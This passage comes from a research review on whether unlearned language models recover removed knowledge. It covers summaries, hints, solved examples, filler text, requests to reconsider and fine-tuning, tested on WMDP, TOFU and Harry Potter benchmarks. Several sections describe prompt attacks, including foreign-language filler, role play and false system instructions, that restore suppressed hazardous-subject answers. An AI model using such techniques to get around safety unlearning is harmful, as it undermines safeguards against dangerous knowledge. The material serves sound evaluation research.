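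Shortcuts can easily be mistaken for knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the subject out of one model's training data, yet it scored 39.9 percent on the full test with no context. The guessing correction would give it a $k$ of 0.20, the same as the unlearned model in the invented example. The filtered model scored 34.7 percent on the robust set, and filtered models scored at about chance on the cloze set. On the full test, the score of a model never trained on the subject is therefore a better baseline than 25 percent. If $g$ is that score, the correction becomes $k=(a-g)/(1-g)$.

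The robust set may also be too strict. A model that knows biology can sometimes tell which of four statements is true without seeing the question, so some of the 405 discarded questions may have tested real knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues also considered whether filtering had left their models unfamiliar with multiple-choice questions. They trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice examples, after removing those that might teach the filtered subject. Both gained about two percentage points on the robust set, so the gap between them remained.

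### Scoring free-text answers

Free-text questions remove the options, but they need some way to decide which answers are right. Many benchmarks use ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with the reference answer in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. If the reference is "The author was born in Kuwait City", the wrong answer "The author was born in Paris" shares five of the reference's seven words, while the correct answer "Kuwait City" shares only two. Singh and colleagues compared ROUGE-L with human judgments on 360 answers and found poor agreement.

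Other studies have tested how well ROUGE ranks whole models. The method comes from *OpenUnlearning* (2025), which compares 30 models trained with the forget set and 30 trained without it. A metric's faithfulness is the probability that a random model from the first group scores higher on it than a random model from the second, so 0.5 is chance. ROUGE's faithfulness was 0.72 in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026). In *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), which tested a model that takes images as well as text, ROUGE-L's faithfulness was 0.87, and it ranked second of 13 metrics overall.

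These results don't contradict Singh and colleagues, because a metric can score many single answers wrongly and still rank models fairly well on average. But experiments on in-context relearning compare one model under different prompts, and a prompt can change the wording of an answer without changing what the model knows. In an example from Peng and colleagues, the prompt contained the answer to a question about Al-Kuwaiti's writing. After NPO, the model repeated the phrase "elements from Middle Eastern culture" from the prompt, then ended with an invented "Gulf-Fieber". Copying like this raises a word-overlap score. Peng and colleagues also avoid scoring by the probability of the correct answer, because a high probability may only mean that the model is reproducing the context.

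The usual alternative is to have another language model judge the answers. Singh and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash give a yes-or-no verdict on whether each answer matched the reference, and six people checked 360 of these verdicts. Gemini's verdicts closely matched theirs, and all six agreed with one another on 96.7 percent of the cases. But the six saw Gemini's verdict before giving their own, and the questions had short factual answers, which are easy to mark.

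Judges agree less on vaguer criteria. *GRACE* (2026) had three models grade the same responses and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Alpha was 0.91 when they judged whether a model had preserved answers it was supposed to keep, but 0.66 when they judged whether it had leaked answers it was supposed to forget.

Whether questions are multiple-choice or free-text can matter even more than the choice of metric. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on related text after RMU and tested it on WMDP in both formats. Its multiple-choice accuracy, based on the probability of each option, rose from 30.9 to 48.1 percent, close to the original model's 51.8. Its free-text score from GPT-4 rose only from 1.9 to 2.2 out of 10, compared with 5.9 for the original, because most of its answers still repeated a single token. Much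 of the knowledge seems to have survived, but the model could not express it in free text. When Hu and colleagues first set to zero the weights that RMU had corrupted, the same fine-tuning raised the free-text score to 4.8.

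## Can a summary or a hint bring back facts it does not contain?

Hu and colleagues got an unlearned model to produce book titles again by fine-tuning it on text that left the titles out. A prompt might do the same without changing the weights. Researchers have tried summaries of a novel, one-line descriptions of a person and prompts that ask a model to finish a text. Several models did better with this help, but none of the researchers gave the same prompts to a model that had never been trained on the removed material, so it is hard to know how much of the gain came from recall.

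### Summaries of Harry Potter

Lynch and colleagues ran the first direct test in February 2024, on the "Who's Harry Potter" version of Llama-2-7B-Chat. Before each test prompt, they put the opening lines of the first book, a one-paragraph summary of the series or a three-paragraph summary. GPT-4 wrote the summaries, which were meant to leave out the answers to the test prompts. The short one names Harry, Hermione Granger, Ron Weasley, Hogwarts and Lord Voldemort, and describes little beyond Harry's struggle against Voldemort. The long one adds Dumbledore, the Muggles and a prophecy linking Harry to Voldemort.

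They measured the effect with Familiarity, a score that Eldan and Russinovich had devised. GPT-4 wrote 300 prompts for it, each based on a passage from the books, and each gives partial information for the model to complete. In the version that Lynch and colleagues used, the model adds 20 tokens and GPT-4 grades the result from 0 to 3. A 3 means that the completion contains names or details unique to Harry Potter that were not in the prompt. A 2 is for typical themes, such as wizards, that the prompt did not hint at. A 1 is for what might be a lucky guess. If $n_3$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of completions with the top two grades, and $N$ is the number of all completions, the score is

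$$\text{Familiarity}=\frac{n_3+0.2\,n_2}{N}$$

In one test prompt, Ron casts a spell by accident. The original model continued the story with Hermione shrinking, while the unlearned model continued it with a portal opening in the living room.

Without any added text, the unlearned model scored 0.09. This was 77 percent below the original model, which must therefore have scored about 0.39. Adding either the opening lines or the summaries raised the unlearned model's score. When the original model got the same text, the unlearned model still scored lower in every comparison, but by less than 77 percent.

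*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), which proposes a way to make unlearning hold up better against such prompts, reports a similar test with exact scores:

| Text added to the prompt | Original model | Unlearned model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.533 | 0.044 | 92% |
| Summary | 0.575 | 0.071 | 88% |
| Passage from the books | 0.705 | 0.037 | 95% |

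The summary raised the unlearned model's score by 0.027, about 6 percent of the score lost to unlearning. With the weights in the formula above, that is roughly three more top-grade completions per hundred. The original model gained slightly more, 0.042. Passages from the books helped the original model a lot but did not help the unlearned one. Lynch and colleagues, in contrast, had found that the opening lines helped.

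Book passages may be a poor cue because Eldan and Russinovich trained the model to continue such passages with generic words. About a third of the training text was synthetic discussions, blog posts and encyclopedia-style entries about the books, so the model had also been trained on text somewhat like summaries.

Scores from different papers are not comparable. The original model scored 0.29 when Eldan and Russinovich tested it, about 0.39 in the second study and 0.53 in the third. Eldan and Russinovich also found that GPT-4 graded inaccurately, and they checked their final model's completions by hand.

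### What a higher Familiarity score can mean

When a model produces a detail that the context doesn't mention, that can be strong evidence of suppressed knowledge. One of Eldan and Russinovich's prompts is about the special transport that rescues stranded wizards. The original model answers "Knight Bus" and the unlearned model answers "Magic Express". If the unlearned model answered "Knight Bus" after being given a summary that never mentions the bus, the name would almost certainly have come from its weights, because a model could not work it out from a general description of the plot.

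An average score can rise for other reasons, most obviously copying. The grading instructions tell GPT-4 to look for references that are in the completion but not in the prompt. They have slots for the test prompt and the completion, but not for a summary. If GPT-4 did not see the summary, a name copied from it would have scored a 3. Some copied names would also have been correct. For example, one of the published prompts is a sentence about Harry's best friends for the model to continue, and the short summary names both friends.

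A summary can also change what a model writes about. After reading about a school for wizards, any model is more likely to write about magic, and each such completion could score 0.2. Testing a model never trained on the books would show how much of the rise came from copying and from this shift in subject. The opening lines of the first book are a cleaner cue because they introduce the Dursleys and don't mention Hogwarts, but the two studies disagree about book text.

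Nearly every large model was trained on text about Harry Potter, so a model without that training is hard to find. Phi-1.5 comes close because it was trained only on synthetic text. When Eldan and Russinovich repeated their experiment on it, they had to train it on the books before they could make it unlearn them. The original Phi-1.5, given the same summaries, would have been a reasonable control.

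Suppressed knowledge is still the most likely explanation for at least part of the gain, because other tests suggest that the unlearned model kept much of the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. Lynch and colleagues found that, with no summary in the prompt, the unlearned model beat the original on short-answer trivia about the series. They also trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to pick the right answer to two-option questions from the model's activations. On easy questions, the probes did as well on the unlearned model as on the original. So a summary could have brought out facts that were still in the model, but the test with summaries doesn't establish that it did.

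### Describing a person without naming them

In *RWKU*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) tried hints on models that had unlearned facts about famous people. Of their nine ways of changing a question, one put background information about the person before it, and another added a solved question about the same person. Neither was among the four they singled out as effective on Llama-3-8B, but one of those four resembles a hint because it describes the person and asks for the name.

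In *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026) applied 13 unlearning methods to Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that accepts images as well as text. The methods were meant to make it forget the faces of three public figures, Alex Ferguson, Chris Christie and George Osborne, but still recognize seven others. The researchers showed the model 100 photographs of each person and asked for the name, first without help and then after a one-sentence description. Ferguson's was "He is a veteran football coach known for leading competitive teams." They deliberately made the descriptions too broad to identify anyone.

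The table gives the percentage of photographs for which the model named the right person, for the original and eight of the methods.

| Model | Forgotten people, no description | Forgotten people, description | Retained people, no description | Retained people, description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.3 | 89.7 | 81.1 | 95.0 |
| RMU | 46.0 | 79.3 | 40.6 | 79.9 |
| SLUG | 4.3 | 32.7 | 21.3 | 57.9 |
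| RAZOR | 6.0 | 15.0 | 40.3 | 65.6 |
| WGA | 60.3 | 64.0 | 93.4 | 98.3 |
| SatImp | 79.3 | 84.3 | 98.4 | 98.7 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 0.0 | 4.7 | 0.0 |
| Mmunlearner | 0.0 | 0.0 | 86.9 | 96.7 |
| HFRU | 0.3 | 0.3 | 99.1 | 99.9 |

Models unlearned with RMU or with SLUG, which changes only one layer, gained the most from the descriptions. Models unlearned with RAZOR, which edits selected parts of the image-processing network, gained less. WGA and SatImp, two methods that give some tokens more weight than others during unlearning, had removed little to begin with.

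The descriptions hardly changed the results for the other eight methods. Five of them, including gradient ascent and NPO, had left models that could name almost none of the retained people either, so their resistance to hints came with a general loss of the ability to name faces. The remaining three, Mmunlearner, HFRU and a simpler version of HFRU, resisted the hints and left models that could still name the retained people. But when asked whether a photograph showed a particular forgotten person, Mmunlearner's model answered yes 41 percent of the time. That might be leftover recognition or just a tendency to answer yes.

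Lin and colleagues conclude that many methods hide knowledge instead of removing it. The rise for RMU, from 46 to 79 percent, is weaker support for this than it appears, because the description also helped the original model. The original got 23 percent of the photographs wrong without help, and the description eliminated 54 percent of those errors, compared with 62 percent for RMU. The descriptions also helped RMU's model about as much with people it was never meant to forget, which suggests that unlearning had damaged its general ability to name faces and that the descriptions partly made up for this.

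Rewording the question changed the score by 44 points, compared with 33 for adding the description. RMU's model named 46 percent of the forgotten faces when asked for the person's name, but only 2 percent when the prompt was "Please identify the person in the image." Without a control that adds an irrelevant sentence, it is unclear how much of the gain from the description came from its content.

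The models may also be guessing names from the descriptions alone. Alex Ferguson is one of the first names that a description of a veteran football coach brings to mind. Since his face is in a third of the test images, a model that learned nothing from the image could gain up to 33 points by answering "Alex Ferguson" whenever it saw his description, which would account for all of RMU's rise. The other two people are harder to guess, since "a lawyer and political figure with a direct public style" could describe many people besides Chris Christie. Scoring each person separately would help show whether the models are guessing, as would pairing the descriptions with photographs of strangers.

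### Asking a model to finish a text

A prompt can also give the beginning of a text for the model to complete. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, tried such prompts on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct after making it unlearn two of TOFU's invented authors. They asked 40 questions about these two authors, and when a prompt failed, a second model rewrote it and tried again. A judge model scored how much of the reference answer each response revealed, from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.2 counted as a success.

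Completion prompts succeeded on 72.5 percent of the 40 questions after NPO, 77.5 percent after SimNPO and 75 percent after AltPO, a method that also teaches the model plausible alternative answers. These three results are only one or two questions apart. After RMU, the figure was 95 percent. The other seven kinds of prompt, which ranged from role play to false system instructions, succeeded between 45 and 90 percent of the time. For the original model, Gupta and colleagues report only an average over all eight kinds, which was 87.5 percent.

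These results are probably weak evidence about the effect of partial information. Gupta and colleagues describe the prompts as a partly specified context containing the target information. But the completion prompt in their published examples only presents the question as an encyclopedia excerpt with the answer left blank, and reveals no part of the answer. The model, unlearned with NPO, replied that it had no details about the person. If the other completion prompts were similar, they tested the effect of reframing the question rather than giving a hint.

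The threshold for success is also low. A person who checked ten responses from across the experiment agreed with the judge on seven. In two of the other three cases, the judge had counted a wrong answer as a leak. One model said that Al-Kuwaiti's father was an architect and his mother a journalist. The response scored 0.739, although it matched only the form of the reference answer, which was that his father was a florist and his mother a game developer.

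A model never trained on the authors could also produce sentences like that. Across all 1,280 responses, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.924 with ROUGE-L, and even a model with no knowledge of the authors can score about a third on ROUGE. The two scales are not identical, but such a model might well pass 0.2 on the judge's scale for many of the questions, so the success rates are best read as an upper limit on how much the models recalled.

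### Recall or a better guess?

A hint might reactivate an association that unlearning had suppressed, or it might narrow the range of plausible answers until a guess is likely to succeed. The two can also work together. Let $q$ be the probability of the right answer judging by the hint alone, and let $\lambda$ measure how strongly the model's remaining memory favors that answer over the others. Then the odds of a correct answer are

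$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\lambda\cdot\frac{q}{1-q}$$

With no memory left, $\lambda$ is 1 and the model can do no better than guess from the hint. If $\lambda$ is 10 and 1,000 names are equally plausible without a hint, the model will be right about 1 percent of the time, which looks like successful unlearning. If a hint cuts the list to 20, guessing alone would succeed 5 percent of the time, but this model will be right about 34 percent of the time. The hint raises accuracy by removing competing answers, without strengthening the memory.

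Lin and colleagues explain their own results similarly. They suggest that the description shifts the model's predictions toward a certain kind of person, and the weakened information from the face is then enough to pick out the name. This is plausible, but it requires the model to name the person correctly more often than it would from the description alone, and they did not measure how often that happens.

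Reactivation in the stronger sense means that the cue increases $\lambda$ itself. Eldan and Russinovich thought this might happen with Harry Potter, since models have seen so much text about the books that even a slight hint could trigger related completions. Given a description of the insult that wizards use for people with non-magical parents, their unlearned model still answered "Mudblood". Rowling invented this use of the word, so the model is unlikely to have guessed it from the description alone. But the model got no extra hint, so the example shows only that the association had survived, not that a cue had strengthened it. In *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025), some removed answers returned after an instruction to focus on key words. This is closer to evidence of reactivation, because such an instruction gives a model little to guess from.

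The clearest evidence that hints can bring back more than they contain comes from work on algorithms. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) tested whether models could recover 20 well-known algorithms after unlearning them. Without hints, all three models tested failed to recover the same nine algorithms. Hints raised the recovery rate, and more detailed hints raised it further. With the most detailed hints reported, unlearned versions of Qwen3-4B-Instruct did better on average than the original model.

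The unlearned versions did much better than the original on two algorithms. They succeeded 37.5 percent of the time at reversing the Burrows–Wheeler transform, a rearrangement of text that helps with compression, compared with 0.8 percent for the original. On Hierholzer's algorithm, which finds a route that uses every link in a network exactly once, they succeeded 18.8 percent of the time and the original never did. If the hints had worked by restoring knowledge from training, the original should have done at least as well, since nobody had tried to remove that knowledge from it. The unlearned versions more likely worked out the algorithms from the hints, as in the tiger example from Shumailov and colleagues.

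A model can derive an algorithm because each step has to be there for a reason, but nothing about Al-Kuwaiti's life implies that he wrote a book called *Le Petit Sultan*. Arbitrary facts like this one are the best for testing recall, and TOFU contains many of them. It also has a ready control in the never-trained model. Hu and colleagues made that kind of comparison for fine-tuning, and repeating it with the text in the prompt would show whether a hint alone can bring such facts back.

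## Do solved examples restore knowledge or only the readiness to answer?

If five solved law questions raise an unlearned model's biology score, the model must be drawing on knowledge left in its weights or guessing more often, because the examples contain no biology. In 2024, Doshi and Stickland reported several such rises, including one from 12 to 40 percent. Their figures show that the models gained mostly by answering more of the questions. Whether those extra answers drew on surviving knowledge depended on the model, the unlearning method and the test.

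### Five questions from another subject

Doshi and Stickland tested two small, older models, Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B. They unlearned each with RMU and, separately, with the gradient-ascent-based LLMU. They used WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions and a broader biology test with questions from ten biological and medical subjects in MMLU. For the broader test, the forget set was Wikipedia articles about biology.

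Their five-shot prompts put five solved multiple-choice questions before the real one, each ending with the letter of the right answer. All five came from the same subject, one of 17 other MMLU subjects such as college chemistry, high-school physics, jurisprudence or marketing. Five chemistry questions can hardly teach a model anatomy or nutrition, even though chemistry borders on biology, and they mainly show it that the expected reply is a letter.

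The unlearned models needed that reminder partly because of how the researchers chose them. They tuned each method until the model scored below 20 percent on the removed subject while staying usable elsewhere, except for WMDP, where they used a published RMU version of Zephyr. Random guessing would score above 20 percent, so this rule favors models that often fail to answer.

Dividing a model's overall accuracy by its accuracy on the questions it answered gives the share of questions it answered. For Llama with LLMU, that share was $0.117/0.572 \approx 0.20$ without solved examples and $0.396/0.643 \approx 0.62$ with them. The table shows the five cases where solved examples did better than every other prompt the researchers tried.

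| Model, method and test | Subject of the examples | Overall accuracy | Accuracy when answered | Share answered | Additional answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, LLMU, biology | College chemistry | 0.117 → 0.396 | 0.572 → 0.643 | 20% → 62% | 68% |
| Zephyr, LLMU, biology | High-school physics | 0.074 → 0.259 | 0.472 → 0.535 | 16% → 48% | 57% |
| Llama, RMU, biology | Jurisprudence | 0.136 → 0.376 | 0.342 → 0.424 | 40% → 89% | 49% |
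| Zephyr, RMU, WMDP cybersecurity | Professional law | 0.106 → 0.241 | 0.398 → 0.373 | 27% → 65% | 36% |
| Llama, RMU, WMDP biology | Elementary mathematics | 0.108 → 0.213 | 0.296 → 0.304 | 36% → 70% | 31% |

The last two columns are estimates. The last column divides the rise in overall accuracy by the rise in the share of questions answered, which assumes that the examples left the model's earlier answers unchanged. The biology scores are averages over subjects, so dividing one by another gives only an approximate share.

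For Llama with LLMU, answering more questions accounts for most of the gain. If its accuracy on answered questions had stayed at 57.2 percent, answering 62 percent of the test would have brought its score to about 35 percent. But the additional answers were right about 68 percent of the time, close to the original model's 69.6 percent on the whole test. LLMU had stopped the model from answering these questions but had not removed much of what it knew, and the examples restored its readiness to answer.

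The results for RMU are more mixed. Llama's overall score on the biology test reached 0.376, but would have reached only about 0.26 if all the additional answers had been random guesses. Some knowledge must therefore have survived, though part of it may have been medical knowledge that the forget set never covered. On WMDP, only about a third of the additional answers were right. That is weak evidence of recall, at least for biology, where O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model scored 39.9 percent without having learned the subject. Doshi and Stickland checked that the models' answers were better than random, but a model that favors the longest option would pass the same check.

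*LittleLearner* (2026) describes a model that never learned school material beyond fifth grade, so it had no knowledge of harder material to recall. On mathematics problems above that level, the model scored 6.0 percent without solved examples and 5.9 percent with them, although it adjusted the length of its answers to match the examples.

### How large were the gains?

According to the abstract of the 2024 study, five-shot prompts or simple rephrasing can raise accuracy more than tenfold. Only translation raised it that much, and only for Llama with LLMU. The two cases were the Hindi gain on WMDP biology and a rise from 1.0 to 17.8 percent on cybersecurity in Farsi. Solved examples raised accuracy at most 3.5-fold, from 7.4 percent to 25.9 percent, and the higher figure is about what random guessing would give.

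In seven of the 12 combinations of model, method and test, the best score from any prompt was near or below 25 percent, though many questions still went unanswered. When the starting score is 1 percent because the model hardly ever answers, a many-fold increase is a poor measure of how much knowledge came back.

The researchers tried about 40 prompts on each model and reported only the best. On a test the size of WMDP biology, picking the best of 40 could add two or three points by luck, which is small next to a rise from 12 to 40 percent. A bigger problem is that the best results don't show how well solved examples worked on average. For Zephyr with LLMU on cybersecurity, no prompt beat the plain question, so none of the 17 sets of examples helped.

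Even where the examples worked, they brought out only part of what the models still knew. When Doshi and Stickland trained the unlearned models further on OpenWebText, a general collection of web pages, Llama with LLMU reached 71.3 percent on the biology test and Llama with RMU reached 69.5 percent, compared with 69.6 percent for the original model. In most cases 100 training steps were enough, which is very few for relearning a whole subject. The researchers concluded that unlearning had taught the models to block answers and had left the information in place.

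### Why did examples from WMDP fail?

Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) later got a different result in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*. They put five solved WMDP biology questions before other questions from the same test, using models unlearned with RMU and with ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), which trains a model to avoid words that it associates with expertise in the subject. The examples did not help against either method, which is surprising at first because they were about the removed subject and the earlier examples were not.

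For RMU, the scoring method explains much of the difference. Both studies tested the same published RMU version of Zephyr on plain WMDP biology questions. Scored on its written answers, it got 14.6 percent in the first study and 14.3 percent in the second. Jang and colleagues also scored it by its most probable answer letter, regardless of what it wrote, and it got 30.2 percent with no special prompt. The best prompt Doshi and Stickland found for this model, a Hindi translation, raised its score to 29.3 percent. They counted that as a doubling, but the model does as well on the original questions when scored by its most probable letter.

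In their main comparison, Jang and colleagues gave the model a score of 25 percent on every question it didn't answer in the right format. This puts the RMU model at about 30 percent without examples. If they also scored the five-shot test this way, a model that merely started answering again would have shown almost no gain.

The 2025 study also split the RMU model's results by whether it had written a valid letter. The model's preferred letter was right 38.9 percent of the time when it had, but only 25.2 percent of the time when it hadn't. The second figure is no better than guessing, so getting the model to answer those questions would have added correct answers only by chance. With LLMU on Llama, by contrast, about two-thirds of the additional answers were right. The 2025 study's null result doesn't contradict that gain, because the study did not test LLMU.

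The subject of the examples may also have mattered. Solved WMDP questions could trigger RMU's disruption of activations before the model reaches the real question, and law questions would be less likely to do so. This is speculation, since neither study compared the two kinds of examples on the same model. Diamant and colleagues did vary the examples, and their ELM version of Zephyr rose from 27 to 56 percent with school and college biology questions, but only to 40 percent with WMDP questions. Even the smaller gain is hard to reconcile with the null result for ELM.

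Scoring can't explain why ELM held up in the 2025 test. The ELM version of Zephyr already answered about 90 percent of the questions in the right format, though it got only about 30 percent right, so its readiness to answer had little room to improve. But placing meaningless Hindi filler text before the question raised its score to 57.3 percent, compared with 66.5 percent for the original model. Filler in English or Latin raised it to about 39 percent.

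The Hindi text contained no biology and no solved questions, so the model must have had the knowledge all along. The gain was just as large when Jang and colleagues scored the model by its preferred letter. It also appeared in ELM versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, which gained between 18 and 25 points, but not in the RMU version of Zephyr. The filler also made the right answers much easier to read from the ELM model's activations with linear probes. The researchers don't know why the filler works, but their results show that a model's preferred letters, like its written answers, can fail to reveal what it knows, and that unrelated text sometimes restores more than the readiness to answer.

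### Does the wording of the examples matter?

Solved examples might also help by repeating the phrasing of a removed answer. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found a similar effect in fine-tuning. They made Llama-2-7B-Chat forget ten of TOFU's invented authors, then gave it each author's place and date of birth and asked for the full name.

After unlearning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on one of two sets of questions and answers. One set was about the same ten authors and often mentioned their names, but never asked for them. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in almost the same words as the test. The researchers measured how similar each set was to the test questions by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other, on a scale where 1 means identical. The name questions scored 0.45, and the others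 scored 0.23.

In one comparison, fine-tuning on the other questions about the forgotten authors restored none of their names. Fine-tuning on name questions about different authors restored 20 percent of the names after 11 steps and 80 percent after 23. The rates move in steps of 10 percentage points, so the test probably had about ten names. A model that had never learned about the forgotten authors recovered none of their names after fine-tuning on either set of questions, so the fine-tuning data did not reveal the names.

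Yoon and colleagues trace this to the stock phrases in TOFU's answers, such as "The author's full name is". During unlearning, the model's error rose more on these phrases than on the names that follow them. Fine-tuning on the same phrases made them likely again, and the model also recovered the names.

Their other experiments are less convincing. In one, they fine-tuned an unlearned Llama-2-7B either on passages about Harry Potter or on trivia about other fictional worlds, such as the date of Frodo Baggins's birthday. The passages contained full or partial answers to five of the ten test questions but hardly helped. The trivia brought scores back to the original model's level and sometimes above it, which recovery alone can't explain. This Llama had no chat training, and GPT-4o graded how well each response answered the question, so the trivia may simply have taught the model to give direct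 answers.

They also reran an earlier benchmark's experiments, giving every fine-tuning set the same number of training steps. Fine-tuning on "Lorem ipsum" placeholder text then restored answers about Harry Potter roughly as well as fine-tuning on passages about him. They attribute this to syntax as well, because the placeholder text scored 0.18 for similarity to the target material and the passages scored 0.19. But a measure that gives dummy Latin and English prose nearly equal scores probably captures little about syntax. A simpler explanation is that almost any further training partly undoes unlearning, as training on OpenWebText did.

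In an experiment on WMDP, Yoon and colleagues took a passage from the forget set and replaced the answers to their test questions with nonsense. Fine-tuning on the altered passage restored almost all of the original performance. Fine-tuning on nonsense questions and answers modeled on the test questions restored much less. Recovery depended on how closely the fine-tuning text resembled the text the model had unlearned. If prompts work the same way, solved multiple-choice questions are a poor cue on WMDP, where models unlearn from articles, but should work better on TOFU, where the forget set consists of questions and answers.

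No published study seems to have tested this with solved examples in a prompt. In the closest experiment, the unlearned model received the opening of its own answer, up to the word before the author's name. It then supplied about 90 percent of the names, more than it did from the question alone. The opening only repeated details from the question, and nobody could guess "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti" in full from a place and date of birth. So the names had survived in the weights, and unlearning had mainly blocked the words that lead up to them.

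When the researchers instead trained the model to unlearn using questions they had reworded in many ways, the same opening recovered 30 percent of the names at an early stage and none later.

Singh and colleagues put solved questions from the retain set into TOFU prompts, but their best-of-many scoring doesn't isolate the effect of wording. A direct test would take little compute. One prompt would contain solved questions about retained authors' names, and another would contain other solved questions about the same authors. Both would end by asking for a forgotten author's name. TOFU's never-trained model could serve as the control. If only the name questions brought the forgotten names back, the wording would be responsible.

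### Refused tasks and removed facts

A model trained to refuse a task is supposed to keep the ability to do it and lose only the readiness to use that ability. Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2024) study such tasks in *In-Context Learning Can Re-learn Forbidden Tasks*. Jang and colleagues group the paper with research on jailbreaking, the use of prompts to get around a model's refusals. If unlearning also removed only the readiness to answer, unlearned models should recover about as easily as models trained to refuse.

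Yoon and colleagues made that comparison on TOFU, again with fine-tuning. They trained some models to decline questions about the forgotten authors and unlearned others with gradient ascent or NPO. The models trained to decline stopped giving the names sooner. But when fine-tuned on name questions about other authors, they recovered nearly all the names within a few steps, while the unlearned models consistently recovered fewer. This suggests that unlearning weakened the knowledge itself to some extent. The difference may also reflect general damage from unlearning, which could make a model slower to recover anything.

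## How much context is needed, and does the unlearning method matter?

Adding more context doesn't reliably bring back more knowledge. When Diamant and colleagues varied the amount of context, solved questions helped after only one of five unlearning methods, and the least related questions helped most. In another study, asking a model in a single sentence to reconsider its answer helped more than giving it five solved questions. The unlearning method matters a lot, but context may help less after some methods partly because they damaged the model.

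### More examples, and closer ones

Diamant and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B and Zephyr-7B after unlearning with RMU, ELM, NPO, SimNPO and OrthoGrad, a method that adjusts its forget-set updates so that they don't interfere with the retain set. They put either a passage or solved questions before each WMDP question, and varied the amount of each. The passages came from the forget set, the retain set or Wikipedia. The solved questions came from WMDP, from a new set of harmless questions on neighboring subjects, or from MMLU's high-school and college biology sections.

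They plot the results for passages but do not discuss them, so what they say about quantity applies only to the solved questions. After four of the unlearning methods, accuracy on biology stayed flat as they added examples. After ELM, it generally rose with the number of examples, then dipped slightly at the highest counts. They do not say how many examples it takes for the recovery to begin.

Examples closer to the removed knowledge worked less well. Harmless neighboring questions raised the score of the ELM version of Zephyr to 47 percent, compared with 40 percent for WMDP questions and 56 percent for school and college questions. Corrected for guessing, the best of these scores is about 80 percent of the original model's score with the same examples. WMDP questions probably contain more of the expert vocabulary that ELM teaches a model to avoid, which would explain the order, though nobody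 seems to have tested this.

The order was the same for the ELM version of Llama, but its best score was only 39 percent, up from 33. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model did at least as well, so the rise is weak evidence of recall.

Examples also restored harmless knowledge that ELM had suppressed. On the neighboring questions, the ELM version of Zephyr scored 28 percent without examples, 77 percent with WMDP examples and 93 percent with other neighboring questions as examples. After the other methods, examples often lowered scores. The SimNPO version of Zephyr fell from 67 percent on these questions to 25 percent, the score expected from guessing.

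The design of the examples may be partly responsible. In Diamant and colleagues' sample prompt, the solved question lists no options and gives its answer in words, while the test question requires a letter. Such an example gives information about the subject but doesn't demonstrate the multiple-choice task.

### Format, feedback and a request to reconsider

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Pan and Wang varied the format and subject of the examples independently. Before each WMDP biology question, they put five solved questions about either biology or sociology, with or without answer options. The table gives accuracy in percent, based on the most probable letter. The NPO rows are for the versions that gained the most, both of which had a retain term.

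| Model | No examples | Biology, with options | Biology, no options | Sociology, with options | Sociology, no options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 67.3 | 73.8 | 74.3 | 69.1 | 71.3 |
| Llama, NPO | 25.8 | 37.6 | 26.4 | 33.6 | 28.6 |
| Llama, RMU | 27.2 | 24.7 | 24.7 | 28.4 | 27.8 |
| Zephyr, original | 62.5 | 65.8 | 65.4 | 62.4 | 61.5 |
| Zephyr, NPO | 24.9 | 37.9 | 24.9 | 29.0 | 24.7 |
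| Zephyr, RMU | 31.0 | 26.2 | 26.0 | 31.3 | 30.9 |

After NPO, the format of the examples mattered more than their subject. Removing the options from the biology examples lowered the score by 11 points on Llama and 13 on Zephyr. Replacing biology with sociology while keeping the options lowered it by 4 and 9 points. This makes it more likely that Diamant and colleagues got flat results partly because they used examples without options.

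A model that relies on shortcuts could reach even the best of these scores, 38 percent. NPO had also badly damaged both models, lowering their MMLU scores from over 55 percent to 28 percent for Llama and 24 percent for Zephyr. With sociology examples in the prompt, the unlearned Llama's MMLU score rose to 37 percent, so part of its gain in biology probably came from recovering its general ability to take a test.

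Pan and Wang also turned the five questions into a conversation. The model answered each question, and a simulated user confirmed the answer or gave the right one. The NPO version of Llama then scored between 31 and 33 percent, whether the conversation was about biology or sociology. Every conversation had five questions, so the experiment can't show how recovery grows from turn to turn.

A much shorter exchange had a larger effect. After the model had answered a WMDP question, Pan and Wang asked it to reconsider and give the best possible answer, without telling it whether it had been right. The accuracy of Llama after plain NPO, with no retain term, rose from 24.9 to 47.8 percent, while the original model's fell from 66.9 to 65.5. The NPO model changed its answer on only 26 percent of the questions, so at least 88 percent of those changes must have been from a wrong answer to the right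 one to produce a net gain of 22.9 points. Switching at random from a wrong answer would give the right one only about a third of the time, so the model must have drawn on knowledge in its weights.

In a further test, Pan and Wang told the model when its answer was wrong and removed that option from consideration. Ruling out an option gives information away, but it only raises the guessing rate from one in four to one in three. After gradient ascent, Llama got 67.5 percent of these questions right. Correcting for guesses gives a $k$ of

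$$\frac{0.675-0.333}{1-0.333}\approx 0.51$$

The original model's $k$ on the full test was 0.56, so by this measure about nine-tenths of its knowledge had survived. Five solved biology questions had raised the same method's score on Llama only from 25 to 27 percent. The model had probably been giving the same letter almost every time, and removing that letter revealed its preferences among the other letters.

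RMU behaved differently. Asking either model to reconsider did not help, and with the rejected option removed, the RMU version of Llama got 36.8 percent right, which gives a $k$ of only 0.05. After being told its answer was wrong, it changed the answer only 18 percent of the time.

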